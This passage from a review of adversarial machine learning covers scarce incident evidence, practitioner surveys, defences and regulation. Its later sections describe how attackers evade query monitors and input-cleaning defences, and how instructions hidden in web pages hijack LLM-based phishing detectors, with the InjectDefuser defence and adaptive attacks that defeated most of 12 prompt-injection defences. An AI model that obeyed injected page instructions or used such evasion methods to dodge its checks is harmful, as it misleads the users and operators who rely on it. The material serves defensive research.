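An attack gets into a public database only if someone recognises and reports it. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones but had only 32 AI security incidents. Many of these happened because an organisation had not followed ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The public reports left out crucial details about the company and the application, which made it impossible to investigate the attackers' motives thoroughly.

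Better reports are hard to collect without an agreed format. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) say that AI security incident reporting still lacks practical standards, and propose a classification that would record who was affected and which security measures apply. Until organisations report incidents in a similar way, a database search that finds no attacks is poor evidence of how often they happen.

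### What practitioners have experienced

Anonymous surveys can reveal incidents that companies would not make public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3 per cent) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, and the researchers then asked what had happened.

| What the 24 participants described | Number |
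|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Of the three evasion cases reported among the 139 participants, only one was clearly deliberate. In that case, job seekers guessed at what would work by sending large numbers of applications. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

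The count also missed at least one case. When asked later about a different kind of attack, one participant described users who tested which comments set off the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. This is a black-box evasion attack, but the participant had not connected it with the earlier question about evasion. Another participant had seen evasion only in a penetration test, a trial attack on a company's own systems.

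Participants who considered evasion irrelevant to their work usually had a practical reason. Eleven said that attackers couldn't access the input data, ten said that the attack didn't fit their use of the model, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. Some who did consider evasion relevant saw it as a fault in the model, such as overfitting, rather than a security problem. They would probably record an attack as an ordinary error.

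The survey can't give a reliable rate for any industry. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined because they had never encountered the subject. Only 18 participants worked in healthcare and about seven in finance and insurance.

For a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1 per cent reported enough outside access for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6 per cent reported enough for a black-box attack. The researchers think the small number of exposed systems may help explain why they know of so few incidents.

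Query limits narrow attackers' opportunities further. Of 11 published black-box attacks that the researchers compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 36 per cent of participants allowed outsiders no queries, and another 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100. An attacker who needed 1,000 queries could have made them on about 24 per cent of the systems, most of which had no limit.

These figures probably understate the exposure of banks and insurers. The survey counted both clients and employees as insiders, so a borrower who alters a loan application or a doctor who submits a claim might count as an insider. An attacker can also send an input without seeing the model's answer, as phishers usually do.

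Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers could not use them. The survey therefore cannot show whether participants would have noticed an attack, which is the most relevant question for interpreting the lack of incidents.

### Cheaper methods or unrecognised attacks

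The record may be thin because attackers have easier ways to succeed. Visible noise and stickers were enough for many of the illicit advertisers. Most of the phishing pages in Lei and colleagues' collection got past Google's filter without any changes. Other phishers hide the harmful page from the classifier. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every security layer and that employees at five companies then reported over ten months. The researchers had to build a special tool to overcome cloaking, in which a website shows a harmless page to a security scanner and the phishing page to the victim. The scanner's classifier may therefore label the page it sees correctly without protecting the victim.

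Specialists in network security give a similar account. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real intruders can't see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients or query it, so blind changes to their traffic are more practical. The paper still cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients. That finding rests on data from 2022, and later papers may be repeating it without a new search.

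Attackers who don't compute gradients may still search systematically. Nasr and colleagues point out that they could use random trials. The participant's account of users testing comments against a spam filter describes a manual version of this. The field evidence that attackers rarely use gradients is much stronger than the evidence that they don't optimise their inputs at all.

The other explanation is that organisations suffer such attacks without recognising them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports, from interviews with 28 organisations, that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which awareness was low because practitioners prioritised making the system work. The problem appears to persist, since *AI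 Security Priorities* (2026) lists adversarial input manipulation among the incidents that organisations have no clear way to detect, attribute or repair.

How much an empty search proves depends on its size and on how many attacks the searchers would have recognised. If they examine n randomly chosen cases, would recognise a share d of the computed perturbations, and find none, then with 95 per cent confidence the true share of such attacks is at most about

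3 / (n × d)

For the 100 phishing pages, this gives a limit of 3 per cent if the researchers would have recognised every computed perturbation, and 6 per cent if they would have recognised half. For the 4,353 advertising images, the limit is 0.07 per cent if the search would have caught every one, and 0.7 per cent if it would have caught one in ten. These limits are optimistic because neither sample was random.

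Attackers' preference for easier methods is therefore a good explanation for the advertising images of 2018 and a plausible one for the phishing pages of 2022. It may hold less well today, because an attacker can now ask an AI coding assistant to build a surrogate model and run the search. Simple tricks still take less effort when they work, so attackers would switch to perturbations mainly where operators have learned to stop those tricks.

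In fraud detection and healthcare, no one has published a comparable search, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that attacks aren't happening. A payment that a thief has tuned to get a low fraud score looks like any other missed fraud. Investigators usually have no original to compare it with, because the thief never made the payment that the model would have refused. They have a better chance with an altered medical scan, since the scanner may still hold the original image, but they need a reason to compare the two.

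## Trials of defences and what regulators require

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, exposes a model to perturbed inputs while it is still learning. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

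min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The program can't calculate the inner maximum exactly, so it approximates this maximum by attacking the current model, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples, and repeats the attack because the adjusted model has new weaknesses. With a ten-step attack, each adjustment takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

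Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.2 on unaltered inputs and 3.0 under attack, and another has 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first model, but adversarial training would select the second because its loss under attack is lower, even though it does worse on unaltered inputs.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of hardened image models, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Almost all defences were less robust under AutoAttack than their original publications had reported. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models in the ranking with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages for three of the four tests.

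| Images | Largest change per value | Models | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 62.1 per cent with one. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Bunzel took many of the ordinary networks' ImageNet scores from an older training recipe, so the robust models' loss of accuracy would be larger compared with the same networks trained by newer methods.

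The choice of test also affects how robust a model appears. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists hardened ImageNet models tested with both AutoAttack and 100 steps of projected gradient descent. For 11 of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack, so a developer who used only projected gradient descent would overstate their robustness.

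Training on more data can make a classifier more robust to attack, but it takes a lot of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 model trained on 500 million samples, about seven eighths of them synthetic, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. The model's accuracy was 73.7 per cent under attack and 93.7 per cent without one.

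In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with and without adversarial training on five sets of medical images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent on tissue slides and from 82.9 to 72.6 per cent on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks were right 57 to 74 per cent of the time, while the ordinary ones were almost never right.

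The hardened networks also performed better on blurred, noisy and compressed images in four of the five datasets. On retinal scans altered in these ways, they scored 60.9 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for ordinary networks. A hospital could therefore benefit from adversarial training even if nobody attacks its classifiers. But the images were only 32 pixels wide, and Mouton and colleagues note that training ordinary networks on blurred and noisy images might narrow the gap.

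Using a smaller network may improve robustness with less computation. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested Ma and colleagues' idea that medical models are fragile because they are too complex. On chest X-rays, a five-layer network and a ResNet-50 were both about 97 per cent accurate after ordinary training. Under a projected gradient descent attack, the small network was right 88.4 per cent of the time and the ResNet-50 only 0.8 per cent. They tested only two attacks, both gradient-based, so a different kind of attack might narrow the difference.

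In malware detection, adversarial training can reduce accuracy too much for practical use. When Nasr and colleagues trained a version of Google's file-type model to resist changes to 10 bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 per cent. Training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90 per cent. An attacker could also train a surrogate model in the same way and use it to prepare the attack. Gmail adopted keyed scrambling instead.

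Malware also changes over time, so operators have to keep retraining their detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that strong adversarial training of such detectors reduced the share of malware they caught by 32 to 44 per cent. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training on a wider variety of attacks, which gave better protection against an unfamiliar attacker. This training lowered performance at first, but slightly improved most of the detectors as newer malware appeared.

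Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *RoMA* (2025), a method for identifying who wrote a piece of malware, reportedly outperformed competing methods both on unaltered files and under attack.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the label of a particular input. One way to get such a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, with two classes, this label stays the same for any change δ with

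‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The proof works because a small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the winning label keeps its majority.

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.64, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that length spread evenly would move each value by about 0.0017, less than half a step of an 8-bit image. Changing every value by 4/255, the limit in the ImageNet tests above, gives a length of about 6.1, far outside the guarantee.

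The system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. In their 2019 experiments, Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 copies to certify each image. They could guarantee the correct label for 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs against changes up to a length of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022 by using another network to remove the noise before classification.

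Even an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works can't change the label while staying within the certified distance. But phishers have no reason to stay within it. They can add hundreds of hidden links, rewrite the code or replace the logo, and a guarantee about small pixel changes to a screenshot covers none of these. The defender also can't add random noise to a page's code, because the result would no longer be valid code.

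Other kinds of smoothing suit files better. In 2023, Huang and colleagues smoothed a malware detector by deleting random bytes, and could guarantee correct labels for 91 per cent of files when an attacker inserted, deleted or replaced up to 128 bytes. However, an attacker can easily append thousands of bytes.

### Cleaning the input

When retraining a model is impractical, an operator can try to remove a perturbation from the input before the model reads it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen image encoder. Hardening the encoder would mean retraining the whole model, so the defence instead reduces the number of colour levels in the image and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

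*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) applies similar rounding to malware detection. Attacks succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time against this defence, compared with 28.6 per cent after adversarial training. But the defence needed only 1.76 times the computation of an undefended detector, while adversarial training needed about ten times as much.

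Removing adversarial perturbations from images may recover only part of the lost accuracy. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) trained a network to do this for children's chest X-rays in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*. Projected gradient descent had reduced a pneumonia model's accuracy by up to 67 per cent, and the network improved it by up to 16 per cent.

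An attacker who knows that a defence cleans its inputs can treat the cleaning step as part of the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018, when they examined nine recently published defences. If a cleaning step blocked the gradient, they used an approximation that let it through, and if the step was random, they averaged over many random choices. They completely defeated six of the nine defences and partly defeated a seventh. One of the six used compression, cropping and reduced colour depth, and its accuracy fell to zero.

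### Detecting altered inputs and repeated queries

Detectors of altered inputs can also fail against attackers who take them into account. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors against an attacker who also tried to lower the detector's score, and bypassed all ten. According to Ashraf and colleagues, Yao and colleagues' method of hiding attacks from such detectors is effective on X-rays and retinal photographs. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) states that detecting or removing perturbations does not guarantee robustness when the method misses one.

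An operator can instead try to detect the attacker's search for an input that fools the classifier. A black-box attack sends many slightly different versions of one input, so the system can store a compact fingerprint of each query and raise an alarm when too many are alike. This works best when ordinary users rarely send near-copies. Banks see many legitimate payments that are almost identical, such as monthly rent, so they would need to compare other details, including declined payments and the devices used.

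Query monitoring stops many standard attacks, but Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in 2023 that an informed attacker can get round it. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two inputs can be before the system flags them, then makes later queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. Against several such defences, this raised success rates from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Learning the rule still takes queries, so a limit on queries per account can make the attack harder. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries, for example, must use 50 accounts if each allows 20. Neither monitoring nor query limits help against someone who prepares the attack on a surrogate model.

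### Evidence that is costly to change

Defenders can also rely on evidence the attacker can't easily change. In FraudBench's online payment test, freezing the features a fraudster doesn't control made an attack with full knowledge of the model almost harmless. A malware detector can be designed so that adding content never lowers its score. In a linear model, this means allowing no negative weights, so text copied from a harmless program doesn't help the attacker. But the detector can then no longer use signs that a program is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. Attackers can also still remove or disguise suspicious content.

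Phishing detectors can look for evidence outside the page. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that checks about 60,000 suspicious links a week. It can search the web to find out whether an unfamiliar domain is legitimate, and it catches 91.4 per cent of phishing links. The designers assume that attackers will adapt their pages but can't alter the system's memory of earlier cases. When the system finds enough similar cases, it takes a majority vote of their verdicts, so a page that resembles past harmless ones might avoid a full investigation.

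A detector can also undo some easily made changes to a page before analysing it. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested this in *PhishLang* (2026) with a small language model that runs in a browser extension and analyses a page's code. They ran the attack by Montaruli and colleagues on 6,725 phishing pages, with up to 35 queries per page. One of the attack's 16 kinds of change didn't apply because PhishLang ignores the small icon that a browser shows for a site.

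The attack initially got 899 pages (13.4 per cent) past the model. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then changed the software that prepares the code to skip hidden elements, check where links and forms lead, and decode disguised scripts. They also retrained the model on altered pages to handle changes the software couldn't fully undo. After these fixes, 91 pages (1.4 per cent) got through. The miss rate for individual kinds of change fell from 4.1–20.9 per cent to 0–1.7 per cent.

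PhishLang did worst on pages that use scripts to hide their behaviour, still missing 29 of 198 after the fixes. The researchers collected 411 more examples, retrained the model on them and on altered copies, and raised the detection rate for this group to 97.2 per cent. The fixes also seemed to help outside the test set. When the researchers reran the improved model on data from 42.7 million domains, it flagged 6.9 per cent more sites as phishing than before.

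These tests cover an attacker who sees the model's score but not one who has studied the fixes. The second round used the same kinds of change as the first. The new software recognises particular methods of hiding an element, and Koide and colleagues describe others. PhishLang's code is public and the model runs on the user's computer, so a phisher could try these other methods without being noticed.

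### InjectDefuser and prompt injection

Detectors built on large language models need a defence against instructions hidden in the page. Koide and colleagues designed InjectDefuser, which has three parts:

- The prompt marks everything from the page as untrusted, using boundary markers that an attacker can't predict, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them.
- The system looks up the brand's genuine domains and gives them to the model for comparison.
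- A separate check repairs small formatting errors in the model's answer and treats larger ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The table compares InjectDefuser with a minimal prompt. The attack success rates come from 225 altered versions of real phishing sites, and the false alarms from 250 little-known legitimate sites.

| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False alarms, minimal prompt | False alarms, InjectDefuser |
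|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

InjectDefuser worked well with GPT-5, but Llama 4 Maverick still failed on nearly half of the altered pages. Gemma 3 resisted more attacks partly because it had become more likely to flag any page, and it wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. The differences in false alarms for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast amount to one or two sites and could be due to chance.

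With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 did worse on the real sites than on the imitation pages, where it failed on 5 of 2,000. Grok 4 Fast did about equally well on both, and the other two models did better on the real sites. InjectDefuser added about 3 seconds to the roughly 12 seconds GPT-5 took per site without it. That would be slow for a mail provider checking every link, but it may be acceptable for links that a faster filter has already marked as suspicious.

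Koide and colleagues tested the same messages with and without InjectDefuser, so the figures don't show how it would do against an attacker who had studied it. Other defences for language models have done badly against such attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, not including InjectDefuser, and adapted their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

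### Who needs a hardened model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations would lose more from a hardened model's ordinary errors than they would gain from its resistance to attacks. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same, hardening is worthwhile only when

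z < pA

If an undefended model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, a hardened model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to break even. This threshold excludes the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times as high for the hardened model.

The formula assumes that a hardened model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs, which the image results contradict. A more realistic version uses r, the hardened model's accuracy under attack, and separate costs for a successful attack (cₐ) and an ordinary error (cₙ). Hardening then pays if

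cₐ p r > cₙ (1 − p) z

With the ImageNet averages (r = 0.467 and z = 0.085), if 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a successful attack would have to do about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify the defence. That is plausible for a bank, where a successful attack may be a stolen payment and an ordinary error may only briefly inconvenience a customer. Raff and colleagues agree that the two harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and the lender can't recover it.

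They recommend trying cheaper measures first, such as requiring registration before giving access to the model, adding rules that an attacker can't easily get round, or retraining often enough that attacks stop working. Carefully checking a random sample of decisions also gives an estimate of p, which most operators don't know.

The argument depends heavily on p staying low, and Raff and colleagues accept that attackers will eventually turn to perturbations if companies improve only their ordinary security. They also make exceptions for banks, governments, companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and models that users can examine on their own computers. They think a hardened model was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's malware detector. These exceptions cover much of security and fraud detection, so Raff and colleagues disagree with those who favour hardening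 over fewer cases than the paper's title suggests.

The case for hardening a model is strongest when attackers have a copy of it, because they can test thousands of changes without losing a card or triggering an alarm, and then need only one real attempt. Defenders can respond with adversarial training or, as Gmail did, by switching to a secret model. Developers can't keep a browser extension's model secret in this way, so they have more need of a robust model or a second check on a server.

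### Legal and official requirements

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and doesn't require adversarial training.

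High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses explicitly excludes AI for detecting financial fraud and doesn't mention ordinary spam or phishing filters. Article 15 therefore applies to a bank's credit model but generally not to its fraud model, even though fraudsters have more reason to attack the fraud model.

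Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether that amendment is in force.

In the United States, a law in effect since March 2023 requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, recommends that makers analyse likely threats and test the device's security. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI includes evasion and data poisoning among the threats to consider. FDA guidance explains what the agency expects but is not legally binding,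 and a draft is only a proposal for comment.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, published in March 2025, is voluntary and sets no test that a product must pass. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of a model's behaviour) as the most resilient defences against evasion, but warns that the first two reduce accuracy and the third requires a lot of computation.
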